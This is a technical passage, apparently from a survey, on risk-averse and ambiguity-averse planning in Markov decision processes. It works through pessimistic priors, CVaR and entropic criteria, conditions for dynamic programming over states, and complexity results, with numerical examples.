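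This uses a single prior to explain the choice between the two urns. Suppose that urn B has either 30 or 70 black balls, with equal probability, and that u is linear in money. A $100 bet on either colour then has an expected value of $30 under one composition and $70 under the other. With φ(x) = −(1/α) exp(−αx) and α = 0.05, the bet is worth about $41, compared with $50 for a bet on urn A. Klibanoff and colleagues show that this exponential φ corresponds to constant ambiguity aversion. If utility is minus the cost, maximising the average of φ is the same as minimising the average of exp(αJ), which ranks policies as the entropic measure does with λ = α.

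They think the smooth model's main advantage over Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule is that it separates beliefs from attitudes to ambiguity. Under the worst-case rule, a person with a larger set of distributions may know less or may be more averse to ambiguity, and we can't tell which from the set. An economist might want to know how a contract changes if the worker is more averse to ambiguity than the employer but both have the same information. The smooth model can represent this by giving them the same μ and different φ, whereas there is no known way to change the worker's set in the worst-case model that alters only the worker's attitude.

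Their axioms rely on preferences over bets about which model is right, which is a practical weakness because in many situations nobody could ever settle such a bet. A concave φ means that the person is more cautious with these bets than with ordinary lotteries. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the same formula from preferences over ordinary acts, for people who believe that data could reveal the true law. This fits a decision process with a fixed law if the planner keeps visiting the relevant states and actions.

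### A more pessimistic prior

With the entropic measure, the planner has to minimise (1/λ) log E[exp(λJ(π, θ))] over all policies, including those that learn from experience. The exponential prevents a direct use of the Bellman equation. By the dual representation of the entropic measure, however, the problem is the same as

min over π of max over μ of { Σ μ(θ) J(π, θ) − D(μ‖μ₀)/λ }.

Nature now picks a belief about the models, subject to a penalty for diverging from the prior. For a given policy, the best belief for nature is proportional to μ₀(θ) exp(λJ(π, θ)). Because this belief depends on the policy, the planner cannot compute it first and then optimise the policy against it.

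Bäuerle and Rieder solve this by reversing the order of the minimum and the maximum. The expression is concave in μ. On the planner's side, tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies gives the average of their expected costs under every model. Together with compactness and continuity conditions, this is enough for a minimax theorem, and the problem becomes

max over μ of { C(μ) − D(μ‖μ₀)/λ },

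where C(μ) is the lowest expected cost that a Bayesian planner with prior μ can achieve. Let μ* be the belief that attains this maximum. The ambiguity-averse planner then has an optimal policy that is also optimal for an ordinary Bayesian with the more pessimistic prior μ*. The same result holds for CVaR. In that case nature pays no penalty, but it can multiply each model's prior probability by at most 1/τ.

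Bäuerle and Rieder also conclude that some deterministic policy is always optimal, because an ordinary Bayesian never needs to randomise. This inference fails when several policies tie for best under μ*. In the urn example, μ* gives the two compositions equal probability by symmetry, so a Bayesian with this belief is indifferent between the colours. To the ambiguity-averse person, a bet on either colour is worth $41, but choosing the colour by a coin toss is worth $50. The pessimistic prior therefore identifies an optimal policy only if the Bayesian optimum is unique.

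To solve the Bayesian problem, the planner adds the current belief to the state. After a move from s to s′ under action a, Bayes' rule gives a new belief μ′, with μ′(θ) proportional to μ(θ) P_θ(s′ | s, a). The Bellman equation is

V(s, μ) = minₐ Σ_θ μ(θ) Σₛ′ P_θ(s′ | s, a) [ c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, μ′) ].

This equation accounts for the value of information, since an action that reveals more about θ leads to more useful beliefs. The remaining search for μ* is a concave problem, because C(μ) is a minimum of linear functions of μ, and with two models it is a search over one number. Solving the equation and searching for μ* both take a lot of computation when there are many models, since the belief has one dimension fewer than the number of models.

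### The cautious statistician

Bäuerle and Rieder illustrate the theorem with a textbook problem. A statistician observes a series of independent trials whose success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3. Each observation costs 1. At any point the statistician can stop and choose one of the two rates, which costs 10 if the choice is wrong and nothing if it is right.

Let μ be the belief that the rate is 1/3. An immediate verdict for the likelier rate has an expected cost of 10μ or 10(1 − μ), whichever is smaller. A success changes the belief to μ/(2 − μ), and a failure changes it to 2μ/(1 + μ). The paper's recursion has 2μ/(1 − μ) for a failure, which must be a misprint, since it would change a belief of 1/2 to 2.

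If the statistician makes one observation and follows it, the verdict is wrong with probability 1/3 under either rate. The expected cost is 1 + 10/3 = 13/3, or about 4.33, which is lower than that of an immediate verdict when μ lies between 13/30 and 17/30. One observation moves any belief in that interval outside it, so a second observation never lowers the expected cost. The Bayesian cost C(μ) is therefore 10μ for μ up to 13/30, 13/3 between 13/30 and 17/30, and 10(1 − μ) above 17/30.

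Now suppose the prior is μ₀ = 0.1. Deciding for 2/3 immediately is then the gamble from the earlier sections, and entropic aversion with λ = 0.1 again raises the probability of the loss to 0.232. This pessimistic prior is below 13/30, so the statistician still decides at once and gets the gamble's score of 1.59.

With CVaR and τ = 0.2, nature can raise the belief from 0.1 to as much as 0.5. The statistician observes first, because observing has a cost of 4.33 under both rates and therefore a CVaR of 4.33, while an immediate verdict has a CVaR of 5.

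Ties matter in this example as well. For every λ above about 0.19, the pessimistic prior is 13/30, and a Bayesian with that prior is indifferent between deciding at once and observing first. At λ = 0.5, deciding at once has an entropic score of 5.51 and observing first has a score of 4.33. Deciding at once with probability 0.39, and observing first otherwise, has a score of 3.59.

### Percentiles and soft-robust mixtures

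A planner may find it easier to state a confidence level than a degree of aversion. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) looks for the policy with the lowest bound y such that J(π, θ) ≤ y with probability at least 1 − δ. The outer risk measure is then value at risk with tail share δ. Planners who build ambiguity sets to cover the true law often have this goal. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) applies the criterion when both costs and transitions are uncertain, and notes that it becomes robust optimisation when the confidence level reaches one.

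One case is easy to solve. Suppose that the transition law is known and the costs are uncertain, with a joint normal distribution. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The expected total cost is a sum of the uncertain costs with weights x, so it is normal too. As Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, explain, the percentile bound is then

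mean cost + z × √(xᵀΣx),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the costs and z is a normal quantile, about 1.64 for δ = 5%. Standard solvers can minimise this over x.

Uncertain transition laws make the exact problem NP-hard. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor also proposed an approximation whose error shrinks like 1/√(δN), where N is the number of observations of the least observed state-action pair. The approximate problem is not convex either, but general search methods found useful policies.

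*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) also objects that the percentile criterion ignores average performance and, like any use of value at risk, the size of losses beyond the percentile. For δ = 0.2, for example, the statistician with a prior of 0.1 would score an immediate verdict at zero. Ruan and colleagues defend value at risk as easier to estimate. In their simulation with 1,000 samples from fat-tailed distributions, a planner picked the better of two actions more often by comparing estimated values at risk than by comparing estimated CVaRs.

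Lobo and colleagues instead minimise a soft-robust mixture,

(1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR,

where both terms refer to J(π, θ) and w lies between 0 and 1. They show that this equals the worst expected cost when nature can multiply each model's prior probability by any factor between 1 − w and 1 − w + w/τ, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. As with Osogami's weighted averages of CVaRs, nature can't dismiss the favourable cases completely. For the statistician with w = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, the belief can rise from 0.1 to 0.3, so an immediate verdict has a score of 3 and is still the better choice.

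This criterion is also NP-hard to optimise. For small problems, Lobo and colleagues find the best deterministic stationary policy with an integer program. For larger ones, they approximate the problem with a robust decision process that averages the models' transition laws instead of their expected costs and lets nature reweight the models separately in each state.

Averaging the laws can greatly change the expected cost. Suppose that a broken machine costs 1 per period and stays broken each period with probability 0.5 or 1, each equally likely. With γ = 0.9, the expected cost is 1.8 in the first case and 10 in the second, an average of 5.9. Under the averaged law, the machine stays broken with probability 0.75, and the expected cost is only 3.1. This law describes a machine whose chance of recovery is redrawn at random every period, so that chance is unlikely to stay at zero for long. Averaging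 therefore understates the plan's cost in this example, whereas reweighting the models separately in each state can only make a plan's cost look higher.

The difference affects how much a planner should trust a cost estimate. A planner who picks the policy with the lowest estimated cost tends to pick one whose estimate is too low, which is called the optimiser's curse. Lobo and colleagues prove that the curse disappears on average if the planner has the right prior and minimises the mean of J(π, θ) for a fixed law. In a test with five states, planning with the observed frequencies underestimated the cost considerably, planning with the averaged law underestimated it slightly less, and their fixed-law method did not underestimate it.

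The soft-robust criterion was also tested on a pest-control problem with 51 infestation levels and a record of 300 transitions. The policy for the average model had the highest mean profit, but also a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. A policy designed for the percentile criterion was safer, but had a lower mean and still had a long tail of losses. The soft-robust policies offered a better trade-off than earlier methods. In a cancer simulator, putting more weight on CVaR improved the bad cases on the models used for planning, but the improvement did not fully hold on new models drawn from the same posterior.

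### When the planner can revise the plan

The pessimistic prior tilts the planner's belief once, at the start, and the planner must then update the tilted belief, not the original one. Suppose the statistician with CVaR and τ = 0.2 plans to observe once and follow the result. If the trial fails, the planned verdict is 1/3. But updating the original prior of 0.1 after a failure raises it to only 0.18, and applying CVaR again lets nature choose any belief up to 0.91. The statistician would then prefer to observe again.

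A statistician who reapplies the criterion after every trial stops only when successes lead by one or failures lead by seven. This policy has an expected cost of 14.0 if the rate is 1/3 and 2.9 if it is 2/3. Its CVaR, measured at the start, is 8.5, compared with 5 for an immediate verdict.

Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this inconsistency by applying the outer risk measure at every step, to whatever the planner believes at that point. Over a finite horizon and without discounting, their equation is

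V(s, μ) = minₐ ρ_μ( Σₛ′ P_θ(s′ | s, a) [ c(s, a, s′) + V(s′, μ′) ] ),

where ρ_μ treats θ as random with distribution μ. The Bayesian equation has an average over θ in the same place. Klibanoff and colleagues took a similar step for the smooth model, as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009), in *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, gave axioms for a version that covers several periods.

With nested CVaR, the statistician decides at once, for a score of 5. Observing first would score 6.9, because after a failure even the better verdict would look very risky, with a score of 9.1. This planner foresees the later caution and avoids the series of trials that would raise the score, but also gives up the static plan and its lower score of 4.33.

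The nested score can be lower than the static one. Suppose that a bad model, with prior probability 0.2, leads to a cost of 1, a good model leads to no cost, and there are no decisions to make. Static CVaR with τ = 0.2 is 1. Now suppose that a signal arrives first. It is always green under the good model and equally likely to be green or red under the bad one. After a green signal, the bad model has probability 1/9, which nature can raise only to 5/9, so nested CVaR is 0.78. Lin and colleagues give an inequality in which the nested score is larger, then state the opposite in the text. Neither claim holds in general for a fixed law.

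They tested their method on a gambler who bets up to 5 units in each of six rounds, gains twice the stake after a win and loses the stake otherwise. Betting is profitable on average if the chance of winning is above 1/3, and the true chance was 0.45. With ten past results as data, their planner (CVaR with τ = 0.6) gained an average of 8.8 over 100 datasets, with a variance across datasets of 9.9. A planner that treated the observed frequency of wins as the true chance gained 6.3, with a variance of 26.5. A distributionally robust planner never bet. With 100 past results, the planner that used the observed frequency gained slightly more than theirs, 9.5 against 9.3.

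Much of the advantage on small datasets came from learning. In 40 of the 100 datasets the observed frequency was below 1/3, so the planner who trusted it never bet. The Bayesian risk planner also didn't bet at first in those cases, but started to after seeing more results. Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with a risk-neutral Bayesian who learns in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show how much the risk measure contributed.

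Keeping the belief in the state makes planning slow. The exact method took about 65 seconds for the gambler and 49 minutes for an inventory problem with a similar horizon, compared with less than 3 seconds for planning with a single estimate. An approximation cut these times by more than 90%, with slightly worse results. *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023) and *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use a simpler equation that holds the posterior fixed, and they update the posterior as data arrive. If the outer measure is coherent, this equation is a robust Bellman equation in which nature reweights the posterior separately for each state and action. It is much easier to solve, but the planner no longer accounts for the value of the information an action may provide.

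### Caution that shrinks as beliefs sharpen

Under all these criteria, a planner with a fixed risk measure becomes less cautious as data accumulate, because J(π, θ) varies less across the models that remain plausible. Two proposals from August 2026 explicitly link belief to caution. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) assumes that the environment has one of several hidden types. The planner averages the types' transition laws, weighted by the current belief b, and puts a Wasserstein ball of radius βH(b) around the result. H(b) is the entropy of the belief, −Σ b(z) log b(z), which is largest when all types are equally likely and zero when the planner is certain. The parameter β sets the overall level of caution.

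They chose a Wasserstein ball because it can include disasters that the averaged law gives zero probability. Suppose there are only two outcomes, a distance D apart, and the averaged law gives the worse one probability q. The worst law in the ball raises this probability to q + βH(b)/D, and the worst expected cost is then the CVaR with tail share q/(q + βH(b)/D). This tail share rises to 1 as the belief sharpens, so the planner gradually becomes risk-neutral.

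Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the plan's value is no worse than it would be with the radius held at its maximum, and no better than the average value for a planner who knows the type. If the observations keep distinguishing the types, the plan's value converges to the best achievable for the true type. In a five-state corridor with a possible storm, the gap between the plan's value and that of a planner who knows the type fell from 8.4 with equal beliefs to 4.4 with 95% belief in calm weather.

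Their bridge example shows a problem with using entropy this way. Sprinting across gains a net 99 in benign conditions and loses a net 1,001 in hostile ones, while crawling gains 80 in both. Whatever the value of β, the planner crawls until its belief in benign conditions reaches 1081/1100, or about 98.3%, which is also where a risk-neutral Bayesian switches. The added caution changes no decision because the ball penalises both actions equally. At even odds and with β = 1, the penalty turns crawling's certain gain of 80 into a loss of 682, although the outcome of crawling doesn't depend on the hidden type. An outer CVaR over the two types leaves crawling at 80 and penalises only sprinting. With τ = 0.2, a planner using this CVaR would crawl until the belief reached about 99.7%.

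*Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) tests its method on a simulated drone that has to cross a canyon in unknown wind. The drone hovers until the estimated probability of calm air reaches about 63%, and then flies fast. Across 4,000 simulated flights, the method had higher returns than a planner that always assumed the worst, and was about as safe. An ordinary Bayesian planner did almost as well, because its beliefs were correct and the large penalty for a crash already made it careful. Ganguly and Křetínský expect a clearer benefit when beliefs are miscalibrated, but they did not test this in these flights.

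### When the prior is wrong

That benefit is doubtful in at least one important case, when none of the models considered is true. Suppose that the statistician considers only the rates 1/3 and 2/3, but the true rate is 1/2. Each success halves the odds of 1/3 and each failure doubles them, so the odds never settle. After many trials, the probability assigned to 1/3 is usually close to 0 or 1, and the statistician is almost certain of a false model. The entropy of the belief is then close to zero, so any caution that depends on it almost disappears.

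An outer risk measure doesn't help here either, because it only reweights models that have positive prior probability. A carelessly chosen prior also causes trouble, even if it gives every model positive probability. If the statistician's prior for the rate 1/3 is 0.01, CVaR with τ = 0.2 can raise it only to 0.05, and the statistician decides at once. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys a literature on beliefs that no Bayesian prior can quantify. For a planner with such beliefs, μ₀ and the plan based on it are partly arbitrary.

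The dual representation partly addresses this problem, because it shows that the entropic measure already guards against priors near μ₀. λ can therefore represent distrust of the prior, but it must then also represent the planner's dislike of ambiguity. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) constructs preferences over time that allow for aversion both to subjective uncertainty and to errors in how the decision maker has specified that uncertainty.

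Ruan and colleagues put an ambiguity set around the prior. They treat the costs as uncertain and assume that the true cost distribution lies in a Wasserstein ball around a reference distribution, such as a normal one. They prove that the percentile problem for the worst distribution in the ball is equivalent to the ordinary percentile problem at a higher confidence level, so doubt about the prior makes this problem no harder to compute. When the transition law is also uncertain, their approach covers only deterministic policies and requires an integer program.

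The choice of prior also matters less as data accumulate, provided the prior does not rule out the true model. A Dirichlet prior gives some weight to every distribution over the listed next states, so enough observations will correct a poor prior. But they correct it only for the state-action pairs the planner tries, and a cautious planner may avoid the pairs for which the prior is wrong.

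## Which criteria allow dynamic programming over states

For a convex rectangular set, the robust criterion leads to a Bellman equation over the original states. Most criteria that weight models by a prior do not, so the planner has to track a belief, search for a pessimistic prior, or accept an approximation. Benyamine and colleagues prove that choosing a different risk measure would hardly help, since only three monotone, law-invariant measures are compatible with a Bellman equation over states, and only two of these work when the law stays fixed.

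### Two conditions

Under the two-stage criterion, the score of a policy π from state s is the outer risk measure ρ of its expected total cost J(π, P):

V^π(s) = ρ( J(π, P) ), where P has the prior distribution.

The natural Bellman equation applies ρ to a single step instead:

V^π(s) = ρ( Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ c(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ] ).

The first condition is that this equation holds for every stationary policy. The second is that the lowest achievable value satisfies the same equation with a minimum over action probabilities in front of ρ.

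Each condition must hold in every decision process whose prior makes the laws in different states independent and the set of possible laws convex. These requirements correspond to rectangularity and convexity in robust planning, and without them even the worst-case measure can fail. A measure that fails when they are met therefore fails on the problems best suited to dynamic programming.

If a monotone, translation-invariant measure satisfies both conditions, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. Value iteration and policy iteration find such a policy, with an error bound that shrinks by a factor of γ per iteration.

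### A cost until exit

A process with two states and no decisions shows what can go wrong. Each period in the first state costs 1. The process then stays there with probability X and otherwise moves to an exit state, where it remains at no cost. The planner's prior for X is uniform between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/2, the expected cost for a given X is 1 + X/2 + X²/4 + … = 1/(1 − X/2).

If X is fixed, the mean of this cost is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. This value does not satisfy the Bellman equation with the mean as ρ. The average staying probability is 1/2, so the right-hand side is 1 + ½ × ½ × 2 log 2 = 1 + (log 2)/2, or about 1.347.

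The equation fails because staying for one period is evidence about the law. A process that has just stayed probably has a high X. Bayes' rule changes the uniform density to 2x, which raises the mean of X to 2/3 and the expected further cost to 8 log 2 − 4 ≈ 1.545. Replacing 1.386 with this figure makes the right-hand side 1 + ¼ × 1.545 = 1.386, as required. A recursion over states cannot make this correction, because the process is in the same state before and after the stay.

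If X is redrawn every period, a stay provides no information about the next X. The mean cost is then 4/3, which satisfies the equation because 1 + ¼ × 4/3 = 4/3.

With γ = 1/2, value iteration with the mean converges to 4/3 whether the law is fixed or redrawn. For a fixed law, this is only slightly below the true mean cost of 1.386. With γ = 0.99, it converges to 1.98, while the true mean cost for a fixed law is 4.65. The planner cannot detect this error by checking convergence, because the iteration converges whether or not its limit is correct.

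The worst case and value at risk both pass this test. In the worst case, X = 1 and the cost is 2, which equals 1 + ½ × 2. For value at risk, the cost always increases with X, so the quantile of the cost is the cost at the corresponding quantile of X. For τ = 0.2, that quantile is X = 0.8, and both sides of the equation equal 1.67. But passing in one example does not show that a criterion satisfies the conditions, and value at risk fails once two states have separate unknowns.

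### The characterisation

The theorem covers risk measures that are monotone and law-invariant and do not give every cost the same value. For such a measure:

- With fixed laws, the first condition holds exactly when the second does, and exactly when ρ is the worst case or the best case.
- With redrawn laws, the two conditions are again equivalent, and they hold exactly when ρ is the worst case, the best case or the mean.

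The best case suits an optimist because it evaluates each policy under the most favourable law. A cautious planner who faces a fixed law and wants both a recursion over states and a measure of this kind can therefore use only the worst case. The worst case depends on the prior only through the set of laws it allows, so the planner can't use information about which of those laws are more likely.

Using one risk measure in the objective and a different one in the dynamic programming equation does not help either. Benyamine and colleagues show that, for law-invariant measures, the two would have to be the same.

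### Why so few measures pass

The proof that nothing else works uses another process without decisions. From the start, it moves to a left state with probability Z and to a right state with probability 1 − Z. The expected cost is X from the left state and Y from the right one, and X, Y and Z are independent. Either condition then requires

ρ( γ[ZX + (1 − Z)Y] ) = ρ( γ[Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y)] ).

This equation requires ρ to leave deterministic costs unchanged. Setting Z = 1 then gives ρ(γX) = γρ(X), and positive homogeneity follows. Positive homogeneity excludes the entropic risk measure, which more than doubles when an uncertain cost doubles.

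With Z = 1/2, the equation gives ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) for independent costs, which excludes CVaR and value at risk. For example, if X and Y are uniform between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.2, each has a CVaR of 0.9, but their sum has a CVaR of 1.58 rather than 1.8 because X and Y are unlikely to both be high. A recursion over states scores each unknown separately, so it does not account for this diversification.

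The next step relies on a 2024 representation theorem by Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz. Under this theorem, a monotone, law-invariant measure that leaves constants unchanged and is additive over independent costs must be a weighted average of entropic measures. Their parameter λ can take any value, and negative values describe a taste for risk. The mean corresponds to λ = 0, and the worst and best cases are the limits as λ goes to plus and minus infinity.

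Positive homogeneity rules out almost all of these. Multiplying a cost by k has the same effect as multiplying λ by k and then multiplying the result by k, so the weights must stay the same when λ is rescaled. If the values of λ between 1 and 2 had positive weight, those between 2 and 4 would have the same weight, as would those between 4 and 8, and so on, making the total infinite. Only λ = 0 and λ = ±∞ can therefore have weight, so ρ is a weighted average of the mean, the worst case and the best case.

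Setting Y = 0 gives ρ(ZX) = ρ(Z)ρ(X) for independent, nonnegative costs, which rules out true mixtures. For example, if X and Z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an equal mixture of the mean and the worst case gives each a score of 0.75. Their product should then score 0.5625, but it scores ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 1 = 0.625. Ellsberg's compromise between the best estimate and the worst plausible distribution is a mixture of this kind, so it has no exact recursion over states either. The exit example then rules out the mean for fixed laws.

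A second version of the theorem replaces monotonicity with continuity, which means that small changes in the quantiles of a cost cause only small changes in its risk. The worst and best cases are not continuous, since an outcome with a chance of one in a billion can determine them. Under this assumption, no law-invariant measure works for fixed laws, and only the mean works for redrawn ones. In the proof, additivity and homogeneity imply that the average of n independent copies of X has the same risk as X. This average approaches the mean of X as n grows, by the law of large numbers, so continuity implies that the risk of X equals its mean.

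### Which problems are hard

A problem without a Bellman equation over states can still be easy to solve, as in the exit example, which needs only one integral. But the cases that Benyamine and colleagues collect show that the hard problems are generally the ones without such an equation. In the table, "polynomial" means solvable in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, and the robust and optimistic rows assume a convex rectangular set.

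| Criterion | Outer measure | Fixed law | Redrawn laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known law | mean | polynomial | polynomial |
| Robust | worst case | polynomial | polynomial |
| Optimistic | best case | polynomial | polynomial |
| Multi-model | mean | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Percentile | value at risk | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In a multi-model problem, the planner minimises the average expected cost over several candidate laws. If the true law stays fixed over time, this problem is NP-hard even with two equally likely candidates. Optimal policies also need memory. In the three-state process with γ = 0.9 and p drawn once from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, every stationary policy has a mean cost of 2.37. Repeating an action after a good outcome and switching after a bad one lowers the mean cost to 1.73.

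Benyamine and colleagues list the complexity of outer CVaR and entropic measures as unknown, but for CVaR with a fixed law and a general prior, hardness follows from the multi-model result. The reduction starts with two equally likely models whose costs are never negative and adds a third in which the process goes straight to a zero-cost state. The third model has prior probability 1 − τ and the other two have τ/2 each. The worst fraction τ consists of the two original models, so the CVaR is their average cost. Any fast method for minimising CVaR would therefore solve the multi-model problem.

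Minimizing the worst-case cost is also hard for general nonrectangular sets. Li (2025) proves in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* that it stays hard when the set contains just two fixed laws. The worst-case cost of a given policy is then easy to compute, because it is the larger of the policy's costs under the two laws, so the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the policy.

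Li's proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number corresponds to one round. Under the first law, action 0 has a cost equal to that number and action 1 has zero cost. Under the second law, these costs are swapped. For the list 5, 4, 3, 2, taking action 0 in only the first and last rounds gives a total cost of 7 under either law. No memoryless policy can have a worst-case cost below half of the list's total, and a deterministic memoryless policy achieves exactly half only if the list can be split equally.

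Tossing a coin in every round would also guarantee half of the total, without any search. Li therefore adds a second decision to each round that penalises such randomising, and shows that the problem stays NP-hard for randomised policies. Both results concern policies without memory. In these constructions the first round reveals the law, so a planner who remembers it could avoid all later costs.

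### Treating the law as redrawn

The simplest way to recover a recursion over states is to assume that the law changes every period. Grand-Clément shows that, under this assumption, only the average law in each period matters if the outer measure is the mean. A planner who is unsure about the prior can therefore solve a robust problem over the possible average laws.

The worst case simplifies similarly if nature can pick a new law from the set in every period after seeing the state. Some stationary policy is then optimal, even when the set links different states, and the robust Bellman equation gives the exact optimal cost. If nature must keep the same law throughout, the equation gives only an upper bound.

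But the planner then has no reason to learn, and may prepare for damage that no fixed law could cause. One of Grand-Clément's examples, restated in costs, has two states, no decisions and a cost of 1 for each change of state. The first law sends the process to state 1 from either state, the second sends it to state 2, and the set also contains all mixtures of the two. With γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, the worst fixed law has an expected cost of about 5.0. If nature can alternate between the two laws, it can make the state change every period, which raises the cost to 10.

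### Adding a belief or a budget to the state

A planner who wants to keep the law fixed can enlarge the state instead. In the exit example it is enough to count the periods n that the process has already stayed. The probability of another stay is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the equation

V(n) = 1 + ½ × (n + 1)/(n + 2) × V(n + 1)

gives the correct V(0) = 1.386.

Most problems have no such simple count, so the planner has to track the full belief. Li attributes the difficulty of problems with many models to this continuous state. Even with two models, the number of reachable beliefs may grow exponentially with the horizon. With a risk-averse outer measure, the planner also has to search for the pessimistic prior.

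A budget for nature can be much smaller than a belief. In the model called "lightning does not strike twice", nature may depart from the nominal law P̂ at most k times along any path. The planner adds the number j of remaining departures to the state:

V(s, j) = minₐ max{ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) [ c + γV(s′, j) ], max over P in 𝒫_sa of Σ P(s′) [ c + γV(s′, j − 1) ] }.

When j reaches zero, only the first term remains. The problem has k + 1 copies of each state, so a small budget adds little computation. A small budget can also make the plan much less pessimistic. For example, suppose a gamble costs 10 with probability 0.1 in each of ten undiscounted rounds, and nature can raise this probability to 0.5. The expected cost is 10 under the nominal model, at worst 50 without a budget, and at worst 18 with a budget of two departures.

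Similar dynamic programming equations can hold when the transition laws at different states have limited dependence on each other. An ambiguity set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states, learning the laws at all other states can leave at most k different sets of possible laws for that group. Rectangular sets have k = 1, since knowing the laws at other states doesn't narrow the possibilities. Over a finite horizon in which the process visits each state at most once, extending the state to record which set of laws remains possible gives a problem with at most k times as many states.

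Grand-Clément points out that both models assume the planner can observe nature's past choices. This is a strong assumption because the planner cannot tell from a loss in the gamble whether its probability was 0.1 or 0.5, and so would not know how much of the budget remains. The planner can count nature's departures from the nominal law only in special cases, for example when every departure produces an outcome that is impossible under that law.

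### Nested measures

One can also solve the Bellman equation with the preferred ρ and use its solution as the criterion. For any monotone, translation-invariant measure, the equation has a unique solution and a stationary policy that attains it. This approach nests the outer measure, so the criterion is no longer law-invariant with respect to the total cost.

The resulting value can overestimate or underestimate the risk the planner originally cared about. Suppose a process moves to one of two states with equal probability, and the states' costs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Without discounting, nested CVaR with τ = 0.2 is 0.9, while the CVaR of the expected cost is 0.79. The nested value is higher because it does not account for diversification between the two states.

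In the exit example with X fixed, γ = 0.99 and the same τ, nested CVaR is 9.2, but the CVaR of the expected cost is 15.3. Here nesting does not account for the possibility that a high X persists.

### Gradient methods

A planner can also avoid Bellman equations by starting from some policy and repeatedly adjusting its action probabilities to reduce the criterion. Benyamine and colleagues note that this is possible whenever one can estimate the criterion's gradient. However, a search over only stationary policies may miss the optimum, because the best policy may need memory.

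Such a search can also stop at a policy that is not optimal. When the law is known, a randomised memoryless policy is optimal among all policies if no small change can improve it. Li shows that this fails with two possible laws, using an example in which the planner makes two decisions in a row. Let q be the probability that the planner chooses the second action in the first decision. If the planner then makes the second decision optimally, the worst-case cost is the smaller of q and 1 − 2q.

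This cost is 0 at q = 0, rises to 1/3 at q = 1/3, and falls to −1 at q = 1. A search that starts below 1/3 and follows the slope downward ends at q = 0 and misses the better policy at q = 1.

For convex s-rectangular sets, Li describes how to restore the guarantee that gradient methods reach the optimum, but dynamic programming already works there. For other sets, the known arguments work only if each policy has a unique worst law. Li proves that if the set is finite, this condition makes the same law the worst for every policy. The planner could then optimise against that law, and the problem would no longer involve ambiguity.

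## Risk-averse costs and unknown models together

A planner can dislike bad luck and also doubt the transition law, but most criteria so far cover only one of the two. The robust and two-stage criteria use a policy's expected cost under each law, so they leave out operating risk. CVaR under a known law includes operating risk but leaves out model ambiguity.

To cover both, the planner can replace the expected cost with an inner risk measure. Let X be the random total cost of a policy, and let ρ_P(X) be its risk when P is the transition law. A planner with an ambiguity set 𝒫 minimises

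max over P in 𝒫 of ρ_P(X),

and a planner with a prior over laws minimises

β( ρ_P(X) ), where P has the prior distribution,

for some outer risk measure β.

### One larger ambiguity set

If ρ_P is coherent for every law P, the worst case over P is coherent too. When X never costs more than Y, ρ_P(X) is at most ρ_P(Y) for every P, so the maximum for X is at most the maximum for Y. Adding k to the cost adds k to every ρ_P and hence to the maximum, and multiplying the cost by a positive constant multiplies the maximum by the same constant. The worst case is also subadditive, because under the law P that is worst for X + Y, ρ_P(X + Y) is at most ρ_P(X) + ρ_P(Y), and neither term exceeds its own worst case.

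By the dual representation, the worst-case risk therefore equals the highest expected cost over a larger set of laws, which contains the risk envelope of every P in 𝒫. Nature can pick a law from 𝒫 and then distort it as far as the inner measure allows. The same reasoning applies to a coherent outer measure β, except that nature reweights the prior instead of picking one law.

A planner with both concerns thus solves the same problem as a risk-neutral planner with a bigger ambiguity set. Dynamic programming works if the bigger set is rectangular. This is the case when 𝒫 is (s,a)-rectangular and the planner applies the inner measure at every step:

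V(s) = minₐ max over P in 𝒫_sa of ρ_P( c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ).

If the planner applies the inner measure once, to the total cost, the bigger set is usually not rectangular, even when 𝒫 is.

### Pooling the models or keeping them apart

Suppose a gamble costs 10 with a probability of either 0.05 or 0.15, and the planner considers the two equally likely. The CVaR over the worst 20% of outcomes is 2.5 under the first distribution and 7.5 under the second. If the planner pools the two distributions into one, the probability of a loss is 0.1 and the CVaR is 5.

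| Criterion | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the pooled gamble | 5 | What does the worst fifth of outcomes cost on average, if ignorance of the law counts as part of the luck? |
| Worst CVaR | 7.5 | What would the worst fifth cost on average if the less favourable law were true? |
| CVaR over the worse half of the models, applied to the CVaR under each | 7.5 | What does the worst fifth cost on average, across the less favourable half of the models? |
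| Worst mean | 1.5 | What would the gamble cost on average if the less favourable law were true? |

Two of the values agree because the worse half of the models here consists of a single law. The worst mean suits someone who will take the gamble thousands of times under the same law, since luck then averages out but the effect of an unfavourable law does not. Someone who takes the gamble once has more reason to look at the tail.

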